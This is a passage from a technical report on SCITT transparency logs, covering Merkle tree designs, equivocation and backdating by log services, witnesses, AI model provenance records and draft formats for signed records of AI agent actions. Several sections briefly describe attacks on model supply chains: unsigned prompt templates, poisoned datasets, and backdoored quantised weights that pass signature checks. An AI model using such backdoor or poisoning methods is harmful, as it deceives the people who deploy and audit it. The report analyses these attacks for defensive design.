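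The CCF tree does not add 0x00 and 0x01 prefixes to its hash inputs. The input to a leaf hash is always 96 bytes and the input to a node hash is always 64 bytes, and this difference in length probably gives the same protection as the prefixes. The profile defines inclusion proofs but no consistency proofs.

*COSE Receipts for MMRs* (Bryce, 2026) proposes the other design, the Merkle Mountain Range, for logs with high throughput. It is a row of complete trees, each holding a number of entries that is a power of two. Thirteen entries form trees of eight, four and one. A fourteenth joins the single entry to make a pair, and a fifteenth stands alone. The sixteenth pairs with the fifteenth, and trees of equal size then merge until one tree of sixteen remains, much like carrying in binary addition. This merging keeps the number of trees small, so a billion entries form 13 trees.

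The root of each tree is called a peak. The service writes each node once, directly after the nodes below it, and never changes it. The design needs no special hardware, and slides from the IETF meeting list fast appends, easy copying for auditors and simple removal of old data among its advantages.

An inclusion proof in this structure leads to a peak, and the service signs the peak. The receipt remains valid when the peak later becomes part of a larger tree, because the node is still there. To prove consistency, the service signs the full list of peaks and shows how each old peak connects to a new one. Bryce also includes a node's position in its hash, so nobody can alter an entry's position in a receipt unless the entry is itself a peak.

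The drawback is that a peak commits the service only to the entries below it. In a log of thirteen entries, a receipt for entry 2 does not commit the service to the last five. Two customers who compare receipts therefore learn less about the rest of the log than they would by comparing two roots.

| Structure | Value behind a receipt | Proof for one entry in a billion | Proof that the log only grew |
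|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Latest hash | Up to a billion hashes | Every entry since the older value |
| RFC 9162 tree | Root | At most 30 hashes | At most 31 hashes |
| CCF ledger | Root | At most 30 hashes and the leaf's three parts | Not in the profile |
| Merkle Mountain Range | One peak | At most 29 hashes | A path from each old peak, and any new peaks |

### Two valid receipts for the same position

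All these proofs lead to a value that the service has signed. Nothing in them stops the service from signing two values.

Suppose the company pays the supplier 480 euros but wants the tax office to believe that it paid 840, and the service agrees to help. The company signs a record for each amount, and the service keeps two versions of the log that differ only in entry 5. In the supplier's version, entry 5 records 480 and the root is 68. In the tax office's version, it records 840, which hashes to 21, and the values above it become 86, 57 and, at the root, 08. The service signs both roots, and each party gets a receipt that passes every check. Consistency proofs will not expose the fraud either, as long as the service extends each version separately and always gives each party proofs from the same version.

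Equivocation of this kind requires the company and the service to collude, because the company had to sign both records. A dishonest service can't forge a record in an innocent company's name without the company's key, but it can hide records without help. For example, it could leave the 80-euro refund out of the version of the log that the accountant sees. An agent operator that runs its own transparency service is both issuer and service, so it can equivocate without colluding with anyone.

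Collusion also allows backdating. A service can insert a record today and give it last week's registration time if no outsider has kept a root from the days in between.

The supplier and the tax office can discover the scheme by comparing their receipts, which give the same tree size of eight entries but different roots. The service can still deny it, because its signature doesn't cover the tree size. It can say that someone edited the number and that the roots come from different days. Many other logs avoid this problem by signing a checkpoint, a short text with the log's name, tree size and root. Two checkpoints with the same size and different roots prove the fraud to anyone.

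### Auditors

An auditor with access to the whole log can rebuild the tree, compare its root with the signed one, and repeat the service's registration checks. This catches altered and missing entries in the version the auditor receives, but it does not show whether other people received a different version.

The IETF's Certificate Transparency specification acknowledges that a log can evade auditing by showing different views to different users, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Users could address this by exchanging the roots they have seen, which is known as gossip, but the specification does not define how.

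Gossip would be even harder for agent records. Anyone can read a certificate log, but a log of payments would probably be open only to a few approved auditors, and the service could identify the auditor making each request.

*Transparency Logs*, an article on transparency.dev, a website for developers of such logs, warns that developers often forget some of the checks because passing a few makes the log look verified. Checking that the operator behaves is separate from looking for bad entries, and someone has to do both.

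### Witnesses

A witness routinely makes this comparison. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, describes how the witness receives a checkpoint and a consistency proof from the log, checks that the new state extends the last one it signed, and adds its own signature. It doesn't look at the entries, so the company's payments can remain confidential. In the tax example, a witness that had cosigned root 68 at size eight would refuse to cosign root 08.

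One honest witness can show that a log has only grown, but not that everybody sees the same log, because the service could present a different version of the log to another witness. Relying parties therefore require cosignatures from at least N of M named witnesses.

The service needs 2N cosignatures to get both versions accepted, N for each. An honest witness cosigns only the version it sees first, but a dishonest witness can cosign both. If f of the M witnesses are dishonest, the service can collect at most M + f cosignatures, so the fraud is impossible when 2N > M + f.

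| Cosignatures required | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Witnesses that may be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 2 |

A simple majority of witnesses may not be enough. If two of three must sign, one corrupt witness can sign both versions while each honest witness signs a different one, so both versions get enough signatures. The calculation also assumes that the supplier and the tax office rely on the same list of witnesses.

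*The Agent Record* does not fully prevent a registry from showing different versions of its log to different customers. In the reference deployment, the registry signs a checkpoint every five minutes, which limits backdating to about that interval once a witness has countersigned. Software that checks an agent's history must return "witnessed", "consistent-unwitnessed" or "diverged", but a single independent witness is enough for "witnessed". A registry could show one version to witness A and another to witness B, then give each customer one version with the matching countersignature, and both customers would get "witnessed", the best verdict. The draft notes that any two parties can detect this by comparing what they hold, but they would first have to suspect a problem.

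SCITT does not yet standardize witnesses. Neither RFC 9942 nor RFC 9943 defines the role or a field for a cosignature, although a profile could add both. Adding witnesses would probably be easiest for a service with a Certificate Transparency tree, because it can already produce the consistency proofs that witnesses need. The CCF profile would first have to define a consistency proof.

Cosignatures also do not force a service to let anyone read its entries. A proposed new type of web certificate would use mirrors, which keep full copies of the log, alongside witnesses. In *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, a mailing list discussion of the proposal, a contributor explains that each mirror would be locked into one version of the log and would make its entries public. Browsers would reject any version without enough mirrors, so everyone could read the versions that browsers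 accepted. For confidential agent records, the company would need mirrors run by organisations it trusts with its data, or it would have to log only hashes.

### The witnesses available in late 2026

Several organisations run witnesses that anyone can try, but most are not ready for serious use. Google offers development and staging witnesses on a best-effort basis and is still preparing a production one. It tells users not to rely on the development witnesses for any reason.

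IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page lists a testing and a staging witness, which the company plans to support until December 2029. Its production witness had no launch date in late November. The staging witness accepts up to 100 requests per second, and the company has tested it with 600 per second and 50,000 logs. A witness signs roots rather than entries, so its workload depends on how many logs there are and how often they publish a checkpoint, and an agent that adds many records does not increase it.

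Geomys develops log software and also runs a staging witness. Geomys warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that users have decent odds of encountering bugs and that its monitoring doesn't alert anyone by phone.

There are fewer independent witnesses than witness devices. transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world run 15 small devices called ArmoredWitness, but a single Google team is behind all of them, and transparency.dev counts them as one "reputational unit". Even a rule that required 10 of these 15 would depend heavily on that team.

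Sigsum, a project for logging signed checksums, seems to have the most mature practice. Its users choose a policy that names the logs, the witnesses and the required number of cosignatures. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* describes ready-made policies that ship with the software. The first for production use is sigsum-generic-2025-1. Relying parties for agent records would need similar ready-made policies, since few suppliers could judge which witnesses are independent of a company and its transparency service.

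### Trusted hardware

CCF instead tries to make it impossible for the operator to equivocate. The code that applies the registration policy and the key that signs receipts are both inside the trusted execution environment, so if the code never signs two versions of the log, the operator cannot make it do so. A customer can use the hardware's attestation to check which code is running.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. First, an attacker who breaks the hardware's protection may be able to produce diverging versions of the ledger. Second, a dishonest operator could remove recent entries without breaking that protection. CCF allows a successor network to take over the old ledger after most of the machines fail, and the operator could start the successor from an earlier point. If the payment is entry 51,204, the refund is entry 68,377, and the successor starts from the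 ledger as it stood at entry 60,000, the refund is lost but the payment is still there.

The successor has a new identity, so customers can tell that something happened, but the operator can blame a crash. Birkholz and colleagues advise customers to check that the successor's ledger includes their latest receipts, which a company can do only if it kept them.

Hardware and witnesses complement each other because witnesses would detect two versions of the log even if the hardware failed, and the hardware would enforce the registration policy, which witnesses don't check.

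### Registering with several services

Relying parties can also demand receipts from more than one service. Suppose the supplier and the tax office both insist on receipts from services X and Y. The company and X can still show them different logs. But the records for 480 and 840 euros must both go to Y too. If Y is honest, both appear in its one log under invoice 2207, so the fraud now requires both services to be corrupt.

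Browsers already require proofs from more than one log. *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) restates Mozilla's rule that a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs proofs from two different log operators, and a longer-lived one needs three proofs. The IETF explains that requiring several logs makes collusion between a certificate authority and a log less effective.

The rule works for certificates partly because browser makers impose it on everyone. If each relying party accepts any reputable service, having several services makes the problem worse. The company can register 480 euros with X and 840 with Y. Both services are honest, neither equivocates, and no witness finds anything wrong. Customers in a given market would have to agree on which services to accept, and somebody would still have to read Y's log and notice the contradiction.

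### Rolling back after a key theft

Someone who steals the service's signing key can build a private tree with any record in it, sign the root and issue a receipt that verifies. A relying party that checks only receipts, as Birkholz and colleagues permit, would accept even a record that the company never signed. Checking the company's signature too would prevent that.

If the service's signing key is stolen, Birkholz and colleagues allow the service to roll its log back to a point before the theft, create a new key and issue fresh receipts from there. They also say the service should announce the theft clearly, so that relying parties can ignore receipts signed with the old key.

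Rolling back the log is hard to reconcile with the promise that it is append-only. Suppose the theft happened at entry 60,000 and the service discovers it a month later, after the refund was logged as entry 68,377. The rollback removes the refund along with every other legitimate entry from that month, and relying parties will ignore the company's receipt for it. The company can register the refund again, but with a later registration time. An outsider cannot easily distinguish a real theft from one that the service invented to remove an embarrassing record.

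A stolen key alone does not seem to justify a rollback. The thief can sign false roots but cannot add entries to the real log without access to the service's systems, so the service could keep the log and sign its current root with a new key. If an intruder did get into those systems, witnesses can limit the damage from a rollback. Their cosignatures record the log's length and root before the rollback, and an honest witness will not cosign the shortened log as a continuation of the old one. The service would have to start a log under a new name and explain why, and anyone with a copy of the old entries could check which ones it had dropped.

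## How can SCITT document where an AI model came from?

A trained AI model is a set of files that reaches users through a supply chain, much as other software does. A developer may take a base model from one company, fine-tune it (train it further) on data from several others, and rent computers from a cloud provider. Someone else may test the result. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes that the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that puts it into production.

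A model therefore fits SCITT's original design, and there are few statements to register about it. A developer who releases a version every month and registers eight documents with each would register only 96 documents a year.

A statement about a model has to identify it. A model's release contains the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and smaller files, which may include a template that sets the text software adds around a user's question before the model reads it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works because publishers often sign the weights but not the templates. Signing the whole release, and checking it when the model runs, prevents the attack. An issuer should therefore hash every file, list the hashes in a manifest, and identify the release by the manifest's hash.

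### The CoEvolution bill of materials

A bill of materials lists what a product consists of. The AI version that Evangelos Haleplidis brought to the SCITT working group in July 2026 comes from the CoEvolution project, and Makris, Fournaris and colleagues (2025), in *CoEvolution*, describe the system that would produce it. It is a set of eight linked documents in CycloneDX, a standard format for bills of materials:

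| Document | Content |
|---|---|
| Main document | Connects the other seven |
| Model information | Owner, users, software libraries |
| Datasets | The data behind the model |
| Compliance guidelines | Guidelines that apply to the model |
| Risk report | Risks in the model's design, training and deployment |
| Assessment report | Weaknesses that security tests found |
| Defence report | Protections that the developers added |
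| Gadget list | Components inside the model that detect attacks while it runs |

Two programs in the project's hub write the risk and assessment reports. A third collects alarms from the gadgets in deployed models, updates the bill of materials, and can revoke it if an attacker has compromised the model. The project plans to test all this in factories and connected vehicles.

Under the proposal in the IETF slides, each document would be a separate statement, so a vendor could show a customer the assessment report without disclosing the list of datasets. A revocation would be a new entry that leaves the old one in place, so a factory that had installed the model could still prove what the model's bill of materials contained on the day of installation. If the main document lists the other seven by hash, it records which versions belong together, but the hub then has to issue a new main document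 whenever one of the seven changes.

According to the slides, the bill of materials can provide trust that a model has gone through assessments and hardening "and is now secure for such attacks". Signed reports can support the claim that the assessments and hardening took place, but trust that the model is now secure depends on how good the tests were and which attacks the testers knew about.

Existing bills of materials suggest that the content will need more work than the format. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined bills generated for models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The bills were valid CycloneDX, but many lacked information on limitations, safety risks or intended use, and some descriptions were placeholders. A registration policy that checks only whether a field is present would accept a placeholder.

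Even a complete AI bill of materials can fail to identify exactly which data a model was trained on. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) includes a template for a cancer prediction system. The template gives a SHA-256 hash for the model but identifies the training data only by name, version and ID. If staff at the cancer registry corrected the data and kept the same ID, nobody could tell whether the model had learned from the original or the corrected data. A hash of the dataset would let people with access to the data check which was used.

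### Three issuers and one model

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an open base model to read invoices. An outside evaluator tests it, and a software firm deploys it in an accounting product. All three use the hash of the model's manifest as the subject of their statements, which each of them can compute from the files without agreeing on a name. After some months, the log contains four entries about the model:

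| Entry | Issuer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1,204 | Developer | Bill of materials, with hashes of the model's files, the base model and the datasets |
| 1,377 | Evaluator | The model misread the amount on 60 of 5,000 test invoices (1.2%) |
| 1,502 | Deployer | The accounting product has run these files, unchanged, since 3 March |
| 2,046 | Evaluator | 2,000 of the test invoices were also in the training data; on the other 3,000, the model misread 54 (1.8%) |

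Separate statements suit this case because nobody has to vouch for anyone else's claims. (For parties that do want to sign the same content, engineers from Microsoft and Arm have proposed a joint format.)

In April, when the log has only the first three entries, a company considers buying the product. The company's software verifies the signatures and receipts. The common subject shows that the evaluator tested the same release that the developer documented, so the deployer can't present a good result for another version as a result for this one. If the base model's developer also registers statements, the company can use the base model's hash to follow the chain one step further back.

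If the buyer receives the files, it can hash each one and compare the results with the manifest. But if the deployer hosts the model on its own servers, the buyer can't make this check, and its only evidence that the product runs these files is the deployer's own statement in entry 1,502. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) warns that a provider could serve customers a smaller model than the one they expect.

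The buyer also has to consider whether any evaluations are missing from the log. The developer may have hired three evaluators and asked only the most favourable one to register a result, and the log would have no record of the other two. A developer could ease this suspicion by registering the evaluators' names and the test plan before testing starts.

### How a later statement replaces an earlier one

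In June, the evaluator discovers the overlap with the training data and registers entry 2,046. Birkholz and colleagues say that a later statement from the same issuer about the same subject may supersede an earlier one. But the deployer could keep showing new customers the 1.2% result, with a valid receipt, for years. A careful buyer therefore has to look for later entries, either through a search service or by asking the evaluator.

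Only the evaluator can supersede its own result. A developer who disagrees with the correction can only register an objection under its own name.

The rule is also ambiguous. If the evaluator registers a security test of the same model in July, that statement is later and has the same issuer and subject, but it doesn't replace the accuracy result. Similarly, if the CoEvolution hub signed all eight documents under one subject, the assessment report might seem to replace the risk report. An issuer can avoid this by naming the entry it is replacing or by using a separate subject for each kind of document.

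A new version of the model has a new manifest and therefore a new subject, so a search for the old hash won't find it. Birkholz and colleagues allow for statements that redirect readers to a newer version, and the developer should register such a statement under the old subject.

### How developers sign and log models today

Most of the working practice uses Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software that has its own transparency log. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced an OpenSSF tool for signing models in April 2025. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how the tool works with Sigstore:

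1. The training software proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model.
2. The tool signs the model, and Sigstore's log stores the signature and the certificate.
3. The developer publishes the certificate and an inclusion proof with the model, so users can verify it long after the certificate has expired.

The log also helps a company notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues formalised the signature format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (June 2025). One signature covers a manifest of all the files, which may include datasets. Logging is optional, because a developer can also sign with a bare key or a company certificate. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models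 in its NGC catalogue in this format, but enforcing the signature check at download is still manual.

Such a signature gives little information about how the developer made the files. Sigstore describes trusted provenance as a future step. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI works towards tamper-proof records of provenance metadata.

Two research prototypes already record the training itself. Atlas, from Intel Labs, runs each stage of a model's development in a trusted execution environment. Software there hashes the stage's inputs and outputs and signs a record of the stage with a hardware-generated key. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data. When Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned two models this way, training took less than 8% longer. Verification time grew in proportion to model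 size, but caching cut it by up to half. They call the measurements preliminary. One of the two models was BERT, which is tiny by current standards, and they acknowledge that supporting GPUs, the chips that train large models, is still difficult.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that uses no special hardware. Developers submit their data and settings to a neutral platform, which trains the model and signs a CycloneDX bill of materials. Signing took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per model on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Developers can't run their own code and have to use one of a few approved training procedures. The platform doesn't judge the quality of the data, so it accepts a poisoned dataset if the format is valid. The signed bill of materials will then accurately record that the model was trained on it.

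Of these systems, only CoEvolution's is meant for SCITT:

| System | What it records | Log |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF model signing | Hashes of the released files | Sigstore's, optional |
| Atlas | Each step from data to deployment | An extended version of Sigstore's |
| AIBoMGen | One training run | None |
| CoEvolution | Eight documents about a model | SCITT, proposed |

If a developer only wants to sign a release, Sigstore already seems to offer most of what SCITT would. SCITT becomes more useful once evaluators and deployers add their own statements, because it gives all the statements a common subject and a published registration policy. A developer could also use both by registering an OpenSSF manifest as a SCITT statement.

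### A modified model is a new file

Suppose the deployer quantises the invoice model, storing its weights with fewer bits so it can run on cheaper computers. The new file has a different hash. The deployer can sign it and state that it comes from the developer's model, but a dishonest deployer could do the same with a file that contains a hidden backdoor.

An outsider could test the claim by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined how often this is possible, using the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. After excluding two that had no model weights in that format, the study found that none of the other 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to reproduce the file with certainty. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the build of the software that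 made the conversion.

The build matters because honest conversions with different builds can produce different files. Depending on how a programmer compiled the software, a processor may round once or twice when it multiplies and adds. This sometimes changes the scale the software picks for a block of weights, which changes the stored bytes. In Liu and Tsai's test, the effect on quality was too small to distinguish from zero, but any difference in the bytes changes the hash.

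With more information, the comparison often works. Liu and Tsai tried it on eight files from four repositories that publish their original weights. From the published descriptions alone, they could not reproduce any of the four 4-bit files. After they added the compiler setting and the exact precision of each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight files on an x86 processor. They also needed the publisher's calibration file, which the software uses to identify the weights that matter most. When they recomputed a calibration file from the same text, its values differed slightly, and 141 of the model's 335 parts changed.

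A deployer's statement about a quantised model should therefore include:

- hashes of the original model, the calibration file and the new file;
- the precision of each part;
- the version and compiler settings of the software.

Fine-tuning is harder to repeat, because the data is often confidential and the computing is expensive. Usually only the developer's statement links the fine-tuned model to its base model, unless a system such as Atlas or AIBoMGen observed the training. Sometimes there is no single new file, because a deployment may combine models, prompt templates and adapters (small sets of additional weights) while it runs, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes.

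The evaluator's result doesn't automatically carry over to the quantised model either. The new file probably misreads about as many invoices as the original, but nobody has tested it. An attacker can also design weights that behave well at full precision but badly after quantisation. Liu and Tsai's method cannot catch this, because an honest conversion reproduces the harmful file exactly. Every signature, receipt and hash would be valid, and the evaluator's result would be correct for the original model. To rule this out, the buyer would need an evaluation of the file that the product runs.

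## What would a signed record of an agent's action contain?

SCITT does not prescribe the content of statements, so several people designed records for agent actions in 2026. Their designs are all individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit, and the IETF has endorsed none of them. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless its author posts a new version.

Emirdag's draft maps agent records to SCITT's roles in the most detail. It appeared in April 2026 and expired on 15 October, apparently without a successor. While it was current, the IETF's document tracker listed no responsible area director for it. Developers can still build on the draft, but the corrections Emirdag planned for later versions have not appeared.

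The agent operator signs each record, called an AgentInteractionRecord. The "evidence custodian" that runs the transparency service must have no financial or operational interest in how the agent behaves. The operator will usually be the custodian's paying customer, though, so the custodian is not fully independent. Emirdag expects the relying parties to be auditors, regulators, insurers and business partners who have to check records after the event without the operator's help.

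### Which actions need a record?

Emirdag requires one record for each "material action". An action is material if it does at least one of these things:

- It initiates, authorises or confirms a transfer of money or financial instruments.
- It creates, changes or ends a legal obligation.
- It reads, changes or sends data under regulatory protection.
- It produces a decision that materially affects a person's rights or interests.
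- It changes an external system in a way that nobody can trivially undo.

The 480-euro payment meets the first test, and an airline agent that cancels a booking meets the second. Opening the invoice would probably meet none of the tests, unless the file contains protected personal data.

These tests leave the operator a lot of discretion. Emirdag also advises treating any autonomous action with externally observable consequences as material, which would include a routine email. Two companies with identical agents could therefore produce very different numbers of records. Even a single payment could produce one record or two, because initiating a transfer and confirming it both count, and Emirdag defines separate action types for initiation and execution. An auditor who compares the records with bank statements has to know which number to expect.

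### The record of the invoice payment

The payload is JSON in a canonical form, which fixes the order of the fields and the spacing so that the same data always gives the same bytes. The company signs it as a COSE_Sign1 message. The main fields might look like this:

| Matter | Field | Value for the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | agent_id | urn:example:agent:ap-7 |
| | agent_version | Name and version of the model and of the agent software |
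| Operator | operator_id | urn:example:operator |
| Authority | auth_context (optional) | Permission to pay invoices, valid until 18:00 |
| Action | action_type | payment_execution |
| Times | action_timestamp_ms | 14:02:07.412 |
| | captured_timestamp_ms | 14:02:07.530 |
| Input | input_hash | Hash of what the agent received |
| Tools | tool_calls | Order database (read) and bank interface (write), with hashes of each input and output |
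| Reasoning | reasoning_hash (optional) | Hash of the model's reasoning trace |
| Result | outcome_state | completed |
| | outcome_hash | Hash of the agent's raw output |
| | outcome_summary (optional) | "Paid 480 euros for invoice 2207" |
| References | external_refs | Invoice 2207 and the bank's payment number |
| Rules | jurisdiction, retention_class, policy_refs | Germany, seven years, the company's payment policy |
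| Redactions | redaction_receipts | Hash of the supplier's account number |

The record has no field for an amount. The 480 euros appears only in the optional free-text summary and in the data that was hashed. A supplier who disputes the amount needs either the summary or the agent's original output. Software also cannot easily search the log for payments above a limit.

The record also identifies the model only by name and version. To tie the payment to the exact model files that an evaluator tested, the company can add the hash of the model's manifest to the external references.

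Emirdag makes the agent's identifier the SCITT subject, so the supplier cannot find the payment by its invoice number, which is in the payload.

The written_timestamp_ms field cannot work as Emirdag describes it. He defines it as the time when the custodian admitted the record, and leaves it empty until then. But the company has already signed the payload containing the field, so filling it in would invalidate the signature. The field has to stay empty in the signed copy, and the relying party has to take the admission time from the custodian's receipt.

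### A separate chain for each agent

Each agent has its own hash chain. Six extra fields in the protected header hold the chain's data: the hash of the payload, the previous chain hash, the new chain hash, a sequence number, the time of the action and the agent's identifier. The formulas are

content_hash = SHA-256( payload )

chain_hash = SHA-256( content_hash ‖ prev_chain_hash ‖ action_timestamp_ms ‖ agent_id )

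Suppose the payment is record 8,112 in the agent's chain. The company's software joins these values:

| Value | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Hash of the payment record's payload | 32 |
| Chain hash of record 8,111 | 32 |
| Time of the action in milliseconds since 1970 | 8 |
| Length of the agent's identifier | 4 |
| The identifier urn:example:agent:ap-7 | 22 |

The SHA-256 hash of these 98 bytes is the chain hash of record 8,112, and it goes into record 8,113 as the previous chain hash. Record 0 has no predecessor, so its previous chain hash is 32 zero bytes.

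Because the time and the identifier are inputs to the chain, someone can recompute it from the protected headers alone and see which agent acted when, though both values are still only the company's claims.

An agent that does several things at once still has to put its records in a single sequence, which limits how fast it can produce them. Emirdag allows two ways to do this. The company can keep a queue and number the records itself, or the custodian can number them when it admits them. The second way conflicts with the record's structure, because the number is in the protected header, which the company has to sign before it submits the record. The company would have to ask the custodian for a number before signing.

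### What the custodian checks

Under Emirdag's registration policy, the custodian must refuse a record unless it passes these checks:

- The signature, headers and required fields are valid, and the action type is a recognised one.
- The company registered its signing key beforehand, and the record names both the agent and the operator.
- The action is no later than its capture, and the company submits the record within 300 seconds of capture.
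- The previous chain hash matches the last record, and the sequence number is the next one.
- For payments, credit decisions and access to regulated data, the record contains at least one redaction receipt, which is the hash of a value that the company removed before signing.

The custodian may ask for stronger proof of identity for some kinds of action. At Emirdag's second level, the record must include the permissions the agent held at the time. At the third level, it must also refer to at least one signed credential showing who delegated authority to the agent.

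The 300-second limit makes backdating harder. If the company writes the payment record on Friday but gives Monday as the time of both action and capture, the custodian refuses it. But the limit does not cover the gap between action and capture, so a record that gives Monday for the action and Friday for the capture would pass. A relying party should therefore compare the two times and ask about any long gap.

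The limit could also cause trouble after an outage. Suppose the custodian's service fails at 14:02 and returns at 14:09. Record 8,112 is too old, and the custodian must refuse each later record because its predecessor is missing. The company can give record 8,112 a new capture time, but that changes its payload hash and so its chain hash. It would then have to recompute and re-sign every record in the queue. Emirdag gives no procedure for this.

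Emirdag's rules about keys and action types also conflict. The company must replace its signing key at least once a year and record the change in the chain with the action type key_rotation. Emirdag defines eight action types, and key_rotation is not one of them. Private additions need a prefix such as com.example, so a strict custodian would refuse the record.

### The four-step check

Emirdag gives relying parties this procedure:

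1. Hash the payload and compare the result with content_hash in the protected header.
2. Recompute the chain hash from the four values in the header and compare it with chain_hash.
3. Verify the operator's signature.
4. Check that the sequence number is one higher than the previous record's, or zero for the first record.

If all four steps succeed, Emirdag counts the record as untampered and correctly positioned. That conclusion is too strong, because step 2 takes the previous chain hash from the record's own header and no step compares it with the chain hash of record 8,111. A record from a different version of the chain would pass as long as it had the right number.

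The four steps also don't require the custodian's receipt. A year later, the company could write a new record 8,112 with the amount 840 euros, link it correctly to record 8,111, compute the hashes and sign it. The custodian would never admit this record, but it would pass all four steps, so a relying party who follows only those steps would not find out. A careful relying party would also compare the link with the previous record, verify the custodian's signature on the receipt, and check that the receipt contains the same chain hash.

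### Is a chain hash as good as a Merkle proof?

The custodian signs a receipt containing the record's identifier, chain hash, sequence number and admission time. Emirdag argues that the chain hash serves as an inclusion proof, with "the same structural guarantee as a Merkle tree inclusion proof".

After the custodian signs the chain hash of record 8,112, it cannot change that record or any earlier one without contradicting its own receipt.

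But the proofs are long, as with any hash chain. If the agent has since reached record 20,000, the supplier needs the payload hash and time of each of the 11,888 later records to check that the payment is still part of the chain. At 40 bytes each, that is about 476 kilobytes, compared with at most 480 bytes for a Merkle proof. The longer proof also shows the supplier when the agent took each of those later actions.

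Separate chains also have no common root that customers can compare or a witness can countersign. The supplier can usefully compare receipts only with other holders of receipts for agent ap-7, and there may be very few of them. A custodian that helped the company keep two versions of this one chain would therefore run little risk of discovery.

Without witnesses or some other way to compare versions, SCITT does not guarantee that two relying parties will always see the same version of a chain, although Emirdag relies on it to do so. Toraman (2026) acknowledges in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* that a chain alone cannot reveal that an issuer has signed two diverging versions.

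The custodian's receipt does not follow RFC 9942 either, so standard software cannot check it. Emirdag planned to register the hash chain as a verifiable data structure and adopt the standard receipt format in a later version. That plan still uses the outdated labels −111 and −222.

An operator can avoid most of these problems by sending the same records, with the chain in their headers, to an ordinary SCITT service with a Merkle tree.

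### The Agent Action Capsule

Emirdag's record has five possible outcomes: completed, failed, partially completed, reversed and pending confirmation. None fits a payment that the company's own rules stopped. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026; latest version 24 November 2026) requires a record for every verdict on an action, including refusals, errors and timeouts. Mih argues that a log of successes alone cannot show that the company's controls ever stopped anything.

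Mih also separates an attempt from an observed result. Suppose the agent may pay up to 400 euros alone, and a manager has to approve anything larger. The 480-euro payment could then produce three records, called Capsules:

| Event | Verdict | Effect | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for approval | Waiting for a person | Planned, with a hash of the payment request | Follows the agent's last Capsule |
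| The manager approves, and the software sends the payment | Executed | Dispatched, with the same hash | Supersedes the first Capsule |
| The bank's answer arrives | Executed | Confirmed, with a hash of the answer | Confirms the second Capsule |

The company must not mark the payment as confirmed without a hash of the bank's response, and verification software must reject a Capsule that breaks this rule. If the bank never answers, the record stays at "dispatched". In Emirdag's format, by contrast, the company can write "completed" with a hash of whatever its agent produced, even if that is only the agent's own statement that it paid.

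The second Capsule must have the same action identifier, effect type and request hash as the first. The matching hash prevents the company from presenting the manager's approval of 480 euros as approval of 4,800, but only if the first Capsule includes the hash, which Mih leaves optional.

If the manager says no, the company records a Capsule with the verdict "denied". If a rule stops the payment before it reaches the manager, the verdict is "blocked". But an outsider cannot check that the company records every refusal. Mih acknowledges that an unrecorded refusal looks the same as a request the company never received.

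Several other fields show how far a reader should trust a Capsule:

- One field gives the source of the claim that the action took place. The strongest value means that the control software carried out the action or watched it happen. The weaker values mean that another program reported it.
- Another is true only if a person made the decision. An automatic approval under a policy must say false.
- An identifier marks each period in which the agent's configuration stayed the same. When the company changes the model, it should add a Capsule that opens a new period and names the new model.
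- A Capsule for an old action that the company imports later must say so. Software must treat the date of the action as the company's own claim unless the Capsule cites independent evidence for it.

In 2026, Mih changed how Capsules are registered. In the June version, the whole Capsule is the payload of a SCITT statement. In the November version, only the Capsule's identifier, a 32-byte SHA-256 hash of everything else in the Capsule, goes into the log. This resembles the hash envelope in RFC 9995, but Mih uses a separate content type.

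As a result, the company can register a Capsule without showing its contents to the service. But the service then can't check whether the Capsule has a missing parent, an invalid verdict or a date from last year. Emirdag's custodian checks the equivalent points before admission, whereas here the relying party has to check them.

The supplier, as the relying party, also has more signatures to check. The company may sign the identifier in a small envelope, but this envelope lacks the issuer and subject that SCITT requires, so someone has to create and register a second signed statement with the same identifier. The supplier recomputes the identifier from the Capsule, checks the envelope, checks that the registered statement contains the same identifier, and then verifies the receipt. The envelope identifies its signer only by a public key, so the supplier has to learn from another source that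 the key belongs to the company.

### Action receipts that claim less

Toraman's draft, which is due to expire on 25 December 2026, defines a shorter record called an action receipt. It comes from the operator, unlike a SCITT receipt.

For the payment, an action receipt would record the agent, the person or service it acted for, a risk class, a hash of the payment details, and whether the company can reverse the payment. It would also record the verdict, the rule behind it, and the approver's name and time of approval. The records form a chain much like Emirdag's, but registration with a transparency service is optional.

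The design stands out for its binding list of things an action receipt does not prove. For example, a receipt does not prove that the recorded inputs were true or complete, that the company's policy was adequate, that the agent acted correctly, or that any result followed in the outside world. Toraman forbids implementers to suggest that it does. A vendor who advertised an action receipt as proof that an agent behaved safely would therefore violate the specification.

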